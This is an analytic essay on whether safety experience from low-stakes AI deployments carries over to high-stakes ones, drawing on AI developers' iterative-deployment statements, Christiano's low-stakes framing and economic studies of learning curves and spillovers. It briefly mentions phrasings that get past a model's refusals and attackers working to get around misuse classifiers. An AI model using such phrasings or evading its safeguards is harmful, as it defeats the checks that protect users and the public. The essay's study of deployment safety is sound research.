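# Does safety experience from low-stakes AI deployments transfer to high-stakes ones?

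## The claim that gradual deployment teaches safety

Gradual deployment is the release of AI systems in steps of rising capability or wider access, so that developers can learn from each step before taking the next. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls it iterative deployment. The early steps mostly involve uses where a mistake does little harm, such as drafting an email or explaining a homework problem. Later steps may put similar systems in charge of money, laboratories or infrastructure, where one mistake could do great harm. Developers who defend the practice say that the minor mistakes prepare them for the serious ones. Whether that is true depends on how much safety experience carries over from one kind of use to another. The question is older than AI. Economists have measured how much experience carries over between firms, products and sectors, and safety researchers have studied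 industries where a good everyday record did not prevent a disaster.

### What the developers say

OpenAI set out the argument in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The company wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, and that what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice. So it wanted to release weaker systems first and gain experience of operating them, which would leave fewer situations where developers have "one shot to get it right". Meanwhile, people could work out what they wanted from AI while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of release, such as help to malicious actors, came to outweigh the benefits.

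Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) added a premise about how AI progresses. In a discontinuous world, AI goes from solving toy problems to world-changing ones in a single jump, and developers can only prepare for that jump by treating today's systems with more caution than their powers seem to deserve. OpenAI says it acted on this view when it initially held back GPT-2, an early language model. In a continuous world, the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now believes in the continuous world, but it cautions that lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

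Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument in more detail. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort. This allows for some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. The evidence it cites is decent but imprecise. Researchers can predict scores on broad collections of tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points, and a model very seldom goes from guessing to scoring above 90 percent on a task in one round of scaling. If continuity holds, developers can test their safety methods as capabilities grow and find the assumptions that fail only at higher capability. Release helps because users will probably discover abilities that the company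 has missed.

Shah and colleagues put two limits on the argument. First, they assume that AI progress is continuous relative to its inputs, not to calendar time. If AI begins to automate AI research, many small steps could arrive within a few months, leaving people little time to learn from one before the next. They expect AI systems would then have to do much of the safety work. Second, developers cannot wait to observe severe harms, meaning incidents grave enough to significantly harm humanity, before deciding how to prevent them. So in DeepMind's version, gradual release is a way to find out what models can do and which assumptions are wrong, not a way to learn from catastrophes.

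Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described a concrete plan of this type. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that the company would give a limited group of organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but would not release it generally. Anthropic planned to launch new safeguards with a model from its less dangerous Opus line, refine them there, and eventually release models as capable as Mythos to everyone. In June, it judged the safeguards strong enough and released one such model, Claude Fable 5. The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that detect likely misuse and stop the main model from answering. These extend classifiers Anthropic had been running on earlier models.

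Anthropic did widen the coverage, though. It had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and was no longer certain that this was enough when the model had greater scientific ability and attackers had more resources. For the time being, it sent most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. It seems that the method transferred but the earlier coverage did not. It is hard to tell how much the practice on Opus contributed, since Anthropic did not separate it from the rest of several months' work.

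In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a new model had exposed failures its tests had missed, and took this as further support for iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, asks for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It also mentions "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability", which seems somewhat at odds with the view that AI progress is continuous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, accepts iterative deployment for now but expects abrupt changes that defeat existing precautions. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before quitting, wrote that the company "has thrived by trial and error" while the stakes of failure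 grow, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026).

### Three claims in one

The strongest case for gradual deployment is roughly that nobody can list in advance all the ways a new kind of system will fail, but each system resembles the next closely enough that its failures are informative, and those failures do less harm now than they ever will again. On this view, a developer who keeps everything in the laboratory until the technology is powerful will still meet many of the same failures, with more at stake and no practice in handling them.

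The claim that gradual deployment teaches safety combines three claims that could be true or false separately. The first is that use reveals faults that tests miss. The second is that gradual deployment gives lawmakers, firms and ordinary people time to adapt to AI while its effects are still modest. The third is that lessons from one system make the next one safer, even when the next one does a more dangerous job.

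The claim about faults is the easiest to accept. Developers usually test a system's abilities and behaviour before release, but as OpenAI itself says, these evaluations never perfectly match the conditions of real use. Low-stakes use is, in effect, a long evaluation for high-stakes use, and its conditions don't match perfectly either. If using AI to write emails reveals faults that laboratory tests didn't, using it to run a power grid will presumably reveal faults that writing emails didn't. The claim about society is a large subject of its own, and it could hold even if developers learned nothing. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about lessons.

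Economists use the term learning-by-doing for improvement that comes from experience of making or running something. A crew that has assembled fifty machines of one design will usually assemble the next one faster and with fewer defects. A spillover is experience gained in one firm, product or sector that improves performance in another. If the crew moves to a new design, it will probably start out better than novices would, but worse than it had become on the old design. The transfer rate is the amount of direct experience that one unit of experience elsewhere is worth. If ten months of running chatbots prepared a team for grid control as well as one month of running grid control would, the rate would be one tenth. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic give no figure for this rate in their statements. Their argument for gradual deployment requires the rate to be well above zero for safety,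 which is harder to measure than speed or cost because the worst failures are rare.

### What makes a use low-stakes

Paul Christiano, who researches alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend), defines a situation as low-stakes when no small group of decisions matters much by itself and the only concern is the system's average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. If the system starts to misbehave, its developer can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

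The formal version shows what the stakes consist of. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on what has happened, and T the total number of decisions. Christiano's goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with a perfectly aligned system, should be at most of the order of

ρ × k × √T.

Because the bound grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the shortfall per decision shrinks with use. Standard training provably meets a bound of this form for a class of simple learning problems, and Christiano offers a heuristic argument for neural networks. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that can pile up before correction, is small compared with everything at stake. If a single decision could lose everything, the bound allows that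 loss, and no later decisions would follow to improve the average.

This idea also gives workable definitions for whole uses, not just individual decisions. A use is low-stakes if no single mistake, or small number of mistakes, does irreparable harm, and high-stakes if one mistake or a few can do severe or irreversible harm. Because of the k in the formula, the speed of correction matters as well as the size of an error. A tool that puts the wrong dose into a million medicine leaflets before anyone checks is not low-stakes, even if its work is routine. Low-stakes uses can still add up to serious harm. Christiano points out that a world could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of them decisive, if people could not understand what the AI systems were doing.

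High stakes are also easy to confuse with high capability or autonomy, but each can change without the others. Shah and colleagues illustrate an honest mistake with an agent, an AI model that takes actions with tools over many steps rather than only answering in conversation. The agent runs a power grid and doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line, burns it out and causes a power cut. Its stakes, capability and autonomy all seem higher than those of a writing assistant. But if the writing assistant drafts switching instructions for the grid's human operators, the stakes rise even though the model is the same and still only produces text. If it instead edits and files newsletters unsupervised, in a folder that keeps every old version, its autonomy rises but the stakes hardly change. Using a far stronger model for the same newsletters raises only capability.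 The high-stakes job in the control room may be done by a decades-old controller with a few fixed rules and no general abilities.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind's continuity argument is about smooth growth in capability. But stakes can jump without any change in the model, such as when a utility company connects an existing model to its switches. This weakens the argument whether or not capabilities jump.

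### What there is to carry over

Suppose a developer has run the writing assistant for two years and now wants to run the grid. The developer has gained at least four things from those two years, and there is no reason to expect them all to transfer equally well.

Low-stakes deployment reveals facts about one system's faults, for example that the writing assistant invents references on obscure topics or that a certain phrasing gets past its refusals. These facts are specific to the model and its usage profile, which is the mix of situations it is used in and how often each occurs. A successor built from similar data by similar methods may well share the faults, so the facts are useful for the next writing assistant. Most of them are irrelevant to the grid, because an invented reference doesn't damage transmission lines. But if inventing references is described more abstractly, as a tendency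 to guess confidently when information is missing, it looks a lot like the grid agent's mistake about maintenance. Abstract descriptions apply to more systems, but they are harder to check, because someone has to establish that the tendency is the same in both systems.

It has some statistical confidence from a long run of use without serious trouble, but this is probably the least portable of the four. Two years of drafting without serious trouble are evidence about how that model drafts for those users. The record contains no overloaded lines, so it provides little evidence of how often the system would overload one. It is also a poor guide to attacks, because people have little reason to get around the safeguards on a tool that polishes newsletters. Anthropic expected people to try hard to get around Fable 5's safeguards because its abilities were valuable to them.

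General methods, such as classifiers, staged access, monitoring and deliberate attempts to break a system, should transfer better. They are not tied to one model, and engineers can write them down, teach them and copy them from other firms. But each method works only under certain conditions. Retraining on mistakes requires that someone can observe them and that everyone survives them. A classifier that screens text for dangerous requests is little help on a power grid, where an identically worded switching command can be safe one day and ruinous the next because a line is weak.

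Finally, an organization can become skilled at detecting and repairing faults. Its staff learn which complaints to take seriously, who may withdraw a model at short notice, and how to trace odd behaviour to its cause. Because this skill is not about any particular system, it could in principle transfer furthest, and the best version of the developers' argument probably rests on it. But the skill exists in people and routines, so an organization can lose it through staff turnover, disuse or change, which researchers call organizational forgetting. The skill also depends on the kind of practice that produced it. Low-stakes use offers frequent, visible mistakes and quick feedback, so a team becomes good at releasing, watching and patching. On the grid, the first serious fault may do its damage before anyone can patch anything. The team there needs to recognize danger from near misses, events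 that could have become accidents but did not, and two years of fast repairs may have given it very little practice at that.

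## How economists measure learning and its transfer

Economists model learning from experience with a formula that includes the transfer rate as a term. The formula grew out of cost data from aircraft factories, and much of what economists know about transfer comes from fitting versions of it to labour hours or prices. Such data may be a fair proxy for an AI system's everyday faults, but they are a poor proxy for disasters, for reasons the formula helps explain.

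### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, the director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of each aircraft's cost against its place in the production sequence. Cost fell steeply over the first few aircraft and more slowly afterwards, and on logarithmic scales the line was nearly straight. Wright had little data. One of his cases covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40, according to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*. But later researchers found the same pattern in shipbuilding, machine tools, chemicals and semiconductors.

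A straight line on those scales corresponds to the formula

C = A × E^β.

C is the cost of a unit, in money or hours of labour, and A is the cost of the first one. E is experience, which in the simplest version is just the unit's number in the sequence. β is a negative number that determines how quickly cost falls. Whenever experience doubles, cost changes by a factor of 2^β, so the proportion saved at each doubling is

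learning rate = 1 − 2^β.

A β of about −0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. If the first aircraft takes 100,000 hours of labour, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000 and the eighth 51,200. Each doubling of cumulative output saves the same percentage of labour but requires twice as many aircraft as the previous doubling, so a factory that has already built a thousand learns very little from one more.

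Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* says Wright's figures made 20% the standard learning rate among engineers. Some authors quote the slope, which is the fraction of cost that remains, so an 80% slope means a 20% learning rate. Others apply the formula to the average cost of all units so far. *Cumulative Average Formulation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, gives an example with a 90% slope: if the first 10 units cost $100 on average, the first 20 average $90 and the first 40 average $81.

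Kenneth Arrow brought learning-by-doing into the theory of economic growth in 1962. By then economists wrote Wright's result as labour per airframe falling in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number built, a learning rate of about 21%. Arrow had also surveyed theories of how people learn and concluded that they learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones, according to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*. This fits poorly with a formula that adds one to E for every unit, however routine. The millionth birthday message a chatbot writes would add as much to E as a request that exposed an unknown fault. The number of units is therefore only a proxy for useful experience, and probably a worse one the more repetitive the work is.

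### Adding transfer and forgetting

So far E contains only direct experience, and none of it ever fades. Benkard relaxed both assumptions in a study of the Lockheed L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built in a standard length and a shorter one. For either version, experience at the start of month t is

E(t) = δ × E(t−1) + q(t−1) + θ × r(t−1).

Here q is the number of aircraft of that version that the firm finished in the previous month, and r is the number of the other version. The transfer rate is θ. If θ is 0.7, ten aircraft of the other version add as much experience as seven of that version. The retention rate, δ, is the share of experience that the firm keeps from one month to the next, so organizational forgetting occurs when δ is below one. If δ and θ both equal one, the firm forgets nothing, every aircraft counts in full, and the formula reduces to Wright's.

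Forgetting limits how much experience a firm can accumulate. If a firm makes q units every month and retains a fraction δ of its experience from one month to the next, its experience can never exceed q/(1 − δ) units. Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96% a month, which would limit a firm's experience to about 25 months of output, even after decades in business.

Benkard also assumed that θ is the same in both directions, because workers get better at the tasks that the two versions share. That is reasonable for two lengths of the same airliner, but less obviously so for AI used as a writing assistant and AI used on a power grid. Experience with the harder job might well help more with the easier one than the other way around.

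This example uses invented numbers to show how the transfer rate affects cost. A firm has made 1,000 units of one product and is about to start making another. Its learning rate is 20%, and a firm with no experience would need 100,000 hours to make the first unit of the new product.

| Transfer rate | Experience that counts | Hours for the next unit | Compared with full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
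| 100% | 1,000 units | 10,800 | – |
| 70% | 700 units | 12,100 | 12% more |
| 50% | 500 units | 13,500 | 25% more |
| 10% | 100 units | 22,700 | about twice as much |
| None | a beginner's | 100,000 | about nine times as much |

At a transfer rate of 70%, the firm loses 30% of its experience, but its costs are only 12% higher than under full transfer, because 0.7 to the power −0.32 is about 1.12. Even at a transfer rate of 10%, it gets nearly nine tenths of the saving that full transfer would bring. Forgetting raises costs further, though not dramatically. If the firm with 700 units of experience stops work for a year and retains 96% of its experience each month, it has about 430 units left, and its costs are 31% higher than under full transfer.

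This is reassuring about cost. A developer could read it as support for gradual deployment, since the early units of experience produce most of the improvement and even a low transfer rate supplies plenty of those units.

### One task that did not carry over

The 12% figure assumes that the missing 30% of experience is spread evenly, as if the firm were slightly less practised at everything. But Benkard interprets the transfer rate as roughly the share of production tasks that two products have in common. On that reading, the firm is fully practised at 70% of the work and a beginner at the rest. If we apply the learning curve to each task separately, the average transfer rate is still 70%, but the first unit of the new product takes about 37,600 hours, around three and a half times as many as with full transfer.

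Unfamiliar tasks raise a firm's costs only temporarily. The firm makes costly beginner's mistakes but improves quickly, because the new tasks are on the steep part of their learning curves. After a hundred units, its costs are only about a third higher than those of a firm whose experience transferred fully. One unfamiliar task can also add only a limited amount to the total, since a beginner takes perhaps nine times as long as an expert.

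Risk has no such limit. Suppose a control-room job includes ten tasks in which an error could cause a disaster. In each task, a practised team makes a disastrous error once in a million shifts, and an unpractised team makes one once in a thousand. (These numbers are invented too.) When the chances are this small, the total risk is very nearly their sum, so a team practised at all ten tasks has a disaster about once in 100,000 shifts. A team practised at only nine has one about once in 1,000 shifts, which is a hundred times the risk even though 90% of the tasks carried over.

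Cost and risk are both sums over tasks, but one task can carry thousands of times more risk than another, so the riskiest task can outweigh all the others combined. We can therefore infer very little about risk from an average transfer rate unless we also know which tasks failed to transfer. Practice on those tasks doesn't reliably make up for the failure, because the first error may be catastrophic.

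In well-designed systems, engineers add backups so that an error causes a disaster only if a second check also fails. This greatly reduces the risk, but the risk still depends on the weakest task. If two independent checks each miss one error in a thousand, both miss the same error one time in a million. If the team has never practised the second check and it misses one error in ten, both miss the same error one time in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often. Backups let a system tolerate poorer transfer, but how much poorer depends on whether the same gap in experience affects both checks.

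### Is it really learning?

All of this assumes that experience causes the fall in cost, which is slightly more than Wright claimed. His reasons included more proficient workers, but also spreading set-up time over more aircraft and using tools that let less skilled people do the work. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright never called his result a learning curve, and that only one of his explanations is unambiguously organizational learning. The others fit ordinary economies of scale equally well. Mishina notes that they closely match Adam Smith's 1776 explanation of why a pin factory gains from dividing up the work.

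Statistics often can't separate these causes. In a growing factory, current and cumulative output both rise over time, while the firm is also buying machines. Causation can also run backwards. A well-managed firm has lower costs, so it charges less, sells more and accumulates more experience. Its data would show a learning curve even if nobody there learned anything. Benkard dealt with this by isolating the changes in output caused by factors outside the factory, such as world economic growth and the prices of oil and aluminium.

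Forgetting is hard to detect for a related reason. When production is steady, a learning rate of 20% with no forgetting can look the same as one of 25% with 5% forgetting. Estimates of forgetting have changed considerably as data improved. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found much less forgetting in wartime shipyards than earlier studies had reported, and possibly none.

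An AI developer would face the same difficulty. If its models produce fewer faults each year, deployment experience may be the reason, but the models have also become more capable, the training methods have changed, and the safety teams may have grown.

Mishina tried to avoid the problem by studying one factory, Boeing's Plant No. 2 in Seattle, which built B-17 bombers. A B-17 airframe took 142,837 hours of direct labour in September 1941 and 15,316 by August 1944. A standard learning curve fits these figures with a learning rate of about 28%, but its errors follow a pattern, which suggests that the formula is missing something.

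Mishina considered other explanations for the improvement. New machines and buildings don't explain it, because Boeing had most of them in place by the end of 1942. Boeing had designed the plant for 75 aircraft a month, and at its peak the plant made 362. The bomber became more complicated as the air force added guns, and Mishina found no source that mentioned quality problems. Individual skill doesn't explain the improvement either. Many of the experienced men had enlisted or become supervisors, and the plant set its records largely with women who had held a factory job for only a year or two.

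Work did move through the building faster. An airframe spent about a month and a half there in late 1942 and about half a month in 1944. The head of tooling gave much of the credit to more interchangeable parts, which reduced rework at final assembly. The plant seems to have learned even though its workers kept changing. This offers hope that an organization can build up and keep skill at handling faults, although the plant's routines were for building one aircraft, the B-17.

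### The Liberty ships

The best-known wartime evidence comes from the Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design. Sixteen American shipyards delivered 2,580 of them in about four years. Leonard Rapping analysed the yards' output in 1965 and found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative production was associated with an 11% to 34% increase in output, after allowing for labour and the number of berths. Calendar time made no significant difference. The economist Robert Lucas later praised "the cleanness of the experiment", in which many yards built one design and improved very rapidly with apparently little new equipment.

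*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 1997 draft) draws on uncatalogued records in the US National Archives, mainly those of Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Calship's first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and 273 days to build, and its last took 475,000 hours and 48 days.

Rapping lacked figures for equipment and instead used the number of berths, which hardly changed. But the initial spending on Calship's berths and supporting facilities was only about a third of what the government eventually authorized. Later money paid for bigger cranes, automatic welding and buildings where workers could assemble large sections before lifting them into the hull. The stock of equipment grew almost in step with cumulative output, so a study that left out equipment would attribute its effects to experience. Calship also started on its first ships before the yard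 was finished. Thompson estimated that the low productivity of roughly the first dozen ships could account for perhaps half of the productivity growth.

Managers may have learned from experience which machines to buy, in which case some of the investment was a result of learning. A senior official of the shipbuilding programme told Congress something close to this. Thompson replies that the big investments followed directly from the government's decisions to order more ships. On 16 January 1942, for instance, Calship won a contract for another 109 vessels, and the government approved $2.8 million of new facilities there the same day. This argument seems persuasive about the timing of the spending, but less so about the choice of what to buy, where experience could still have mattered.

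The finding about quality is the most relevant to safety. Yards paid bonuses for fast work and supervised it poorly, and some of the welding was defective. More than a tenth of the Liberty ships developed fractures, a few of them disastrous. Thompson found that productivity was an excellent predictor of whether a ship would fracture. So some of the hours the yards appeared to save by learning were actually saved by building worse ships.

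The draft concluded that learning-by-doing explained almost none of the productivity gain at Calship. Thompson (2001), in the published article of the same title, is more cautious, finding that estimates of the learning rate are sensitive to the new data on equipment and that part of the productivity gain came from lower quality. The later version deserves more weight, and evidence from elsewhere also suggests that the draft's conclusion is too strong as a general lesson. Levitt, List and Syverson found rapid learning at a car assembly plant, with records detailed enough to identify the processes behind it. Organizations do learn from production, but how much they learn is uncertain, and a curve fitted only to cost and cumulative output will often overstate it.

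### From cost to safety

A shipyard recorded its hours when it delivered a ship, but cracks could appear later, at sea. Judging the yards by hours alone would have counted a hurried weld as progress. Similarly, if an AI developer releases each model faster and with less testing per release, its routines may have improved, or it may be skipping checks that would have found problems. Only a separate measure of faults, including those that surface long after release, can distinguish the two.

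Developers can measure learning this way when faults are frequent. For example, a developer can count how often a writing assistant invents references, plot the rate against experience, and test whether a team that has worked on one product starts with a lower rate on the next. The methods of the cost studies apply fairly directly, as do their warnings about investment and time. It would be surprising if experience carried over in every factory that economists have studied but not at all between AI products that share models and staff.

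However, the figures for cost cannot simply be reused for disasters. Even if the chance of a disaster fell by 20% with each doubling of experience, which is a generous assumption, cutting it to a thousandth of its starting value would take 31 doublings, or about two billion times as much experience. The slow rate of learning would then matter far more than a low transfer rate. To find out whether risk really fell this way, researchers would first have to record a long series of similar disasters.

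## Transfer between firms and between sectors

Competing firms do nearly the same work with different people, while firms in different sectors usually differ in both. Transfer between competing firms has been measured fairly well, and the results suggest that a firm does benefit from a competitor's experience, but much less than from its own. The evidence on transfer between sectors is much weaker, and some of it suggests that experience from the wrong setting can be worse than none.

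### Rival makers of the same chip

The best-known estimates come from Irwin and Klenow (1994). *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* uses quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992 to study DRAM, the chips that serve as a computer's working memory. The industry went through seven generations of chip in that time, each made by an average of 18 firms. Buyers could use different firms' chips interchangeably, so differences between products hardly affect the results.

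Learning to make chips largely means reducing defects. When a chip design is new to production, as much as 90% of output may be defective, while an experienced producer may discard less than 10%. Chipmaking is therefore more like safety work than most manufacturing is, but only low-stakes safety work, because a chipmaker can test its chips and throw away the faulty ones.

Irwin and Klenow had no data on each firm's costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. They assumed that each firm chooses its output while taking its competitors' output as given. Under that assumption, a firm with a large share has more reason to hold back, because extra output lowers the price of everything it sells. If it keeps a large share anyway, its costs must be low:

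cost = price × (1 − s/ε).

Here s is the firm's market share, and ε is the percentage by which total sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Irwin and Klenow set ε at 1.8, in line with earlier estimates. If a chip sells for $10, a firm with 9% of the market must have a cost of $9.50, and a firm with 36% must have a cost of $8. This cost is net of the future savings the firm expects from the extra practice, so a firm may sensibly sell a new chip for less than it currently costs to make.

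They then estimated whose past output best explained the fall in costs, defining a firm's experience as

E = own output + α × output of other firms in its country + γ × output of foreign firms.

The transfer rates α and γ averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about a third as much from a competitor's chip as from one of its own. The difference between the two rates is too small to mean anything, so firms learned as easily from foreign competitors as from domestic ones, although many American commentators at the time believed that Japanese firms learned from American ones while keeping their own knowledge within Japan. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found much the same for another type of memory chip. A firm's own experience mattered most, spillovers were significant, and it made little difference whether they came from domestic or foreign rivals.

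Even at a rate of a third, learning from competitors can add up to more than a firm's own experience, because a firm has many competitors. Suppose 18 firms have each made a million chips. Each firm's own output counts as one million units of experience, and the output of the other 17, at a rate of 0.3, adds another 5.1 million. Over four fifths of the firm's experience then comes from its competitors. At a learning rate of 20%, its costs are about 44% lower than if it had only its own experience. Real chipmakers varied a great deal in size, but the rest of the world had typically made more than three times as much as any given firm, enough for spillovers to outweigh the firm's own experience. A firm still learns more from each chip it makes than from each chip a competitor makes, so it has a good reason to produce even if competitors pick up some of the lessons.

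The figure of a third is less certain than its fame suggests. With ε at 1.4 instead of 1.8, the two rates fall to about 0.2, and with ε at 2.2 they rise to between 0.35 and 0.4. A more demanding statistical method gave spillover estimates too imprecise to be very useful, and Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the simpler method may overstate spillovers. When they allowed costs to fall with time as well as with experience, most results held, but for one generation of chip both learning and spillovers nearly vanished. Better equipment is another possible explanation, as it was for the Liberty ships. If all the firms bought it from the same suppliers, costs would fall everywhere as world output grew, which would look like firms learning from one another.

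The estimates also do not show how lessons passed between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or traded information, or firms may have paid for knowledge through joint ventures. Irwin and Klenow obtained data on joint ventures to test whether partners learned more from each other than unconnected firms did, but the results were too imprecise to tell.

### Shipyards, pizza stores and oil wells

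Spillovers in wartime shipbuilding followed the same pattern as in chips. In *Learning from Experience and Learning from Others*, Thornton and Thompson (2001) found that a shipyard gained only a little from each ship that another yard built, but that learning from other yards may have contributed more to productivity growth than a yard's own experience did. For example, with sixteen yards of equal size, if each ship built elsewhere added one tenth as much to a yard's experience as a ship of its own, the other fifteen yards' ships would together count for one and a half times as much as the yard's own.

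A study of pizza stores reveals more about what stops experience from transferring than the studies of chipmaking and shipbuilding do. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (Darr, Argote and Epple, 1995) followed 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, owned by ten different franchisees, for a year and a half. The cost of making a pizza fell as the stores gained experience. That experience passed between stores with the same owner but not between stores with different owners, even though all 36 were franchises of the same corporation.

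Kellogg (2009, *Learning by Drilling*) could locate the barriers more precisely. In the Texas oil industry, a production company such as ExxonMobil designs a well and hires a drilling company to drill it. Kellogg matched 19,059 wells from 1991 to 2005 to the producers that designed them and the rigs that drilled them, and used drilling time to measure productivity. Rigs cost more than $10,000 a day and work around the clock, so engineers save money almost entirely by finishing sooner.

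Over a year, the expected drop in drilling times was 10% for a rig that worked for a single producer, but only 3.9% for a rig that frequently changed producers. Some of the skill was therefore specific to the pair of firms, and neither could use it with a different partner. People in the industry told Kellogg that trouble such as a stuck pipe is easier to fix when the rig's foreman and the producer's representative on site have dealt with problems together before. The result held when Kellogg compared each pair only with itself over time, which is evidence against the explanation that some pairs suited each other from the start and so stayed together.

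Producers also learned from their own wells in other oilfields, at about half the rate they learned from their own wells in the same field. Kellogg detected almost no learning from competitors' wells in the same field. This is surprising because rock differs far more between fields than within them, so a competitor's well next door should be more informative than a firm's own well in another field. Rivalry seems to have stopped the transfer. Companies in the same field often draw on the same oil, so one company's gain may be another's loss, and some producers put confidentiality clauses in their contracts to stop rig crews from passing on what they learned.

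### What helps experience travel

Common ownership helps in both the pizza and the drilling studies, perhaps mainly by bringing people into contact and giving them a reason to be open with each other. Kalnins and Mayer (2004), in *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, found that pizza restaurants in Texas were less likely to fail if their owner already had experience nearby, but that experience in distant places did not help. An owner can easily visit two stores in the same town and move a good manager from one to the other, which is much harder when the stores are several hundred miles apart.

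Silicon Valley's technology industry credits much of its success to engineers changing jobs, but the drilling results are less encouraging about staff movement. When a rig moves to a new client, most of the year's improvement is lost even though the crew moves with it. Kellogg also cites Huckman and Pisano (2006), who found evidence that surgeons' results depend more on their experience at a particular hospital than on their overall experience. If so, part of what looks like individual skill must depend on knowing the hospital's nurses, equipment and ways of working.

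Shared routines can help, but the franchises show that they aren't sufficient. An account from IBM suggests that lessons transfer better when both sites also record faults in the same way. In 1982 IBM engineers, quoted by Irwin and Klenow, described how chip plants at Sindelfingen in Germany and Burlington in the United States regularly compared what was spoiling their chips. They could do this because both plants measured the separate causes of failure, so when one plant did better, the other could see which causes explained the difference. This is IBM's own description, and Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual plants to check it against.

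An AI developer that moves from writing assistants to power grids has some of these advantages. It owns both projects, can transfer staff, and can keep its methods of recording faults. But it lacks experience working with the grid's operators. If drilling is any guide, some of the skill needed to solve problems quickly will develop only as the developer and the utility work together, so years of running chatbots won't have built it. The developer is also moving to a different product, which is harder. Irwin and Klenow's figure of a third applies to firms making the same chip, and they found that experience carried over only weakly from one generation of chip to the next.

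### From the cockpit to the operating theatre

There seems to be no estimate of the transfer rate between sectors comparable to the one for chips. One reason is that sectors have no common unit of output, so it isn't clear how many flights would equal one operation. Researchers instead tend to trace a single method or study a single economy. In *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, Field (2018) disputes the common view that wartime production laid the foundations for America's postwar growth. He argues that the mass production of ships, aircraft and munitions had little relevance afterwards, because the country never again needed that mix of goods under those conditions. On this view, even the large gains from learning in shipyards and bomber plants were mostly specific to building ships and bombers.

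The best-documented transfer of a safety method is the checklist, which surgeons took from aviation. Pilots work through short lists before critical stages of a flight so they don't rely on memory for steps they have taken thousands of times. The World Health Organization (WHO) developed a 19-item version for surgery. Its designers tried to follow aviation's rules for checklists, such as keeping to one page, using simple sentences and tying items to actions that can still correct a problem. Surgery had to supply the items themselves, which included the use of antibiotics to prevent infection and of a device that monitors the patient's oxygen.

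Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. Deaths fell from 1.5% of the 3,733 patients studied before the hospitals introduced the checklist to 0.8% of the 3,955 studied afterwards, and complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The hospitals took between a week and a month to introduce it, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. All of them already had the antibiotics and the oxygen monitors but had used them inconsistently. The checklist may therefore have worked mostly by getting staff to do what they already knew they should do.

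The WHO estimated that worldwide use of the checklist could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the results. Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared three-month periods shortly before and after each of 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, adjusting for differences in patients and operations.

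| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Patients before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Patients after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the checklist saved nobody. The results are compatible with odds of death anywhere from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the whole measured fall was real and due to the checklist, it prevented about 60 deaths in three months, a large benefit for such a simple measure. The data do rule out anything close to the halving that Haynes and colleagues reported, though that result rests on few deaths, about 56 before the checklist and 32 after, judging by the reported percentages.

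Ontario's large share of low-risk patients doesn't seem to explain the difference. About 60% of patients there had ambulatory surgery, meaning that they didn't stay in hospital, and such patients seldom die. But among the Ontario patients who did stay in hospital, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, even though it started slightly above the rate in the eight hospitals.

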